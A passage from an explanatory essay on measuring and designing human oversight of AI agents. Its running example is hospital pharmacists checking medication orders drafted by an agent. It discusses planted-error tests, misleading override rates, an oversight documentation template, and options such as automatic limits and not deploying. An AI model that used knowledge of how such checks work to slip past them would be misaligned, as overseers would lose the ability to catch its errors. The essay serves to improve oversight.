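It is less clear that planting threats makes officers better at finding real ones. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the officers may have learned to recognise the images, many of which stayed in use for years. Neither study compared officers who see planted threats with officers who don't. Planting can also do harm if an officer learns that the system didn't plant anything and assumes that the bag is safe. The airport also had no usable record of false alarms, so an officer who suspected every bag would have got a perfect score.

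### Records that mislead

The override rate doesn't show what share of an agent's mistakes the overseer catches, though it is the most common measure in the records that organisations already keep and might use to avoid the expense of planting errors. Suppose the pharmacists at each of two hospitals correctly reverse 10 orders out of 1,000, an override rate of 1%. In one hospital the agent made 10 mistakes and the pharmacists caught them all. In the other it made 100 and they missed 90.

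One way to tell the hospitals apart is to recheck a random sample of the orders their pharmacists approved. In 100 approved orders, the recheck should find no errors in the first hospital and about nine in the second. This works only if the person rechecking the orders can recognise the errors. Preferably, that person also doesn't know what the original pharmacist decided.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the overseers may be reversing correct outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates together with the reasons for rejection and the time spent on reviews, and reading individual cases closely. It also warns that complaint counts can mislead, since people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences.

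A pharmacist can properly approve a repeat order for paracetamol in five seconds, but approving chemotherapy that quickly would be alarming. The hospital should therefore compare review times for similar orders and check whether pharmacists slow down for the risky ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking would have found more defects.

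Other signs of effort were less useful. People who fixed a defect did not type faster or move the cursor more, and their keyboards were idle for a larger share of the time, perhaps because they were reading. Participants' confidence was no more useful. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 where they fixed the defect and 3.5 where they missed it.

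An organisation can also learn from the real errors its overseers missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for samples of AI-written work, what kind of human review it received, which defects turned up later, how serious they were, and how long they took to find. The hospital could keep the same record for medication orders. The record would show which real errors the planted errors did not represent, but a short record could mean either that pharmacists miss few errors or that the errors they miss are not discovered.

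### Writing the oversight down

None of these records shows what the overseers were supposed to catch, or whether they had the means to do it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting both. The example entries here are for the hospital's pharmacists:

| Part of the template | What the organisation describes | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals, risks and measurable outcomes | Correct orders on time. Risks include a wrong dose and an empty store |
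| AI system | Functions, inputs and outputs, autonomy, known failures | Drafts orders from notes. Confuses drugs with similar names |
| People in the task | Skills, discretion, duties and intentions of those who use the system or whom it affects | Doctors, the patient, patients on other wards |
| Organisation of the task | Reporting lines, rules and resources | Doctors sign their notes. All wards share one store |
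| Oversight task | Purpose, goals, outcomes, and risks that the oversight itself creates | Catch at least 95% of wrong doses. Review may delay urgent drugs |
| Oversight technology | Functions, signals and ways it can fail | A display of the store's stock, which may be an hour out of date |
| Overseers | Competence, authority, responsibilities and intentions | Pharmacists, who may refuse any order without a manager's consent |
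| Organisation of the oversight | Teams, procedures, reporting and constraints | Two pharmacists by day, one at night |
| Monitoring | Signals, how to interpret them, how often to look | Compare every order with the patient's record |
| Risk assessment | How overseers judge a risk | Likely harm to this patient and to others who need the drug |
| Decision | Fixed rules or judgment, and a record of the reasons | Refuse doses above the limit, use judgment for the rest |
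| Intervention | Kinds of action and their timing | Correct the order, phone the doctor or suspend the agent |

The organisation fills in the first four rows once. It fills in the remaining rows separately for the people who check outputs in real time, those who watch results over weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained, and those who enforce laws and contracts.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding this on paper is useful, but it doesn't show that organisations that complete the template prevent more harm. An organisation should add two entries that the template lacks: the pass mark for each kind of error, and the date and result of the last test.

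### If the test fails

The hospital should first find out why its pharmacists missed the errors. If they approved orders that emptied the store because their screen didn't show the stock, the hospital can add the stock to the screen and test again. When such repairs aren't enough, it has other options, none of which repairs everything:

| Option | What it can repair | What it leaves | Main cost |
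|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Inattention, fatigue, lack of time | Errors within the limits | Blocks some correct actions |
| Monitoring many cases together | Failure to notice drift or unfair patterns | Harm done before the pattern appears | Analysts and reliable data on outcomes |
| Fewer automated decisions | Overload | Errors in the decisions that remain | More human work |
| Reversible decisions | Errors that people notice late | Errors nobody notices, harm outside the system | Delay |
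| Justification and approval before use | Adoption of systems with untested oversight | Individual errors after approval | Months of trials and hearings |
| Not deploying | All of the system's own errors | Errors people make without it | The system's benefits |

An automatic limit works even when the pharmacist is tired. The store's software could refuse any order that would leave fewer than five doses of the antidote. Occasionally a patient will need one of those five, so a doctor must be able to release them by phone, and somebody should test that too. A limit can only rule out harms that its designer foresaw, and it has to limit the right thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of deployed agent systems ran for at most ten steps before intervention. A step limit gives errors less time to build up, but it doesn't prevent harm from a single step, such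 as deleting a database.

Monitoring many cases together can reveal problems that don't show up in any single case. Suppose the agent normally orders a high dose of a blood thinner for 20 out of 1,000 patients, and one week it does so for 40 out of 1,000. Such a jump would hardly ever happen by chance, but a pharmacist who saw only five of those orders would have no reason to notice it. By the time an analyst notices, about 20 patients may have had too much of the drug. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off: oversight above the level of individual decisions scales well but detects individual harm late. The hospital therefore can't rely on this kind of monitoring alone to prevent a fatal overdose.

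If the pharmacists are overloaded, the hospital can let the agent write fewer orders, or choose a system that needs less review. A system's accuracy doesn't show how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

The hospital might hold non-urgent orders for an hour before the store releases the drugs, so that more decisions can be reversed. Once a nurse has given an injection, it can't be undone, and deleting the order makes the mistake harder to trace.

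These measures all come after an organisation has decided to use the system. Green, who surveyed the 41 policies on government algorithms, proposes changing how agencies make that decision, with "institutional oversight" replacing human oversight as the main way of regulating these algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

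This would keep agencies from adopting a system without testing its oversight and leaving the frontline worker to take the blame, which better displays and longer breaks can't do. It would take time, and people would go without the benefits of a good system while the agency ran its trials. Approval also wouldn't catch wrong decisions made afterwards. And an agency eager for approval could make the test too easy by planting obvious errors and using well-rested reviewers. A reviewing body could guard against this by choosing the planted errors itself and approving the system only until its next major change. Green's proposal is for governments, but the board of a private hospital could require the same evidence before buying an agent.

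The last option is to withdraw the system or not deploy it at all. A failed test doesn't settle whether the hospital should do this, because people also make mistakes without the agent. Suppose that out of every 10,000 orders, 25 wrong ones reach patients with the agent, compared with 40 when doctors wrote the orders themselves. If the errors are equally serious, switching the agent off would harm more patients. If the figures are reversed, the hospital should switch the agent off, however much it paid for it.

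Many organisations won't have figures like these for their agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that testing its behaviour thoroughly is too expensive for most organisations that use one. They can still narrow the agent's job until they can afford to test how it behaves. The hospital might let the agent write orders for the 20 most commonly used drugs and leave the rest to its doctors.
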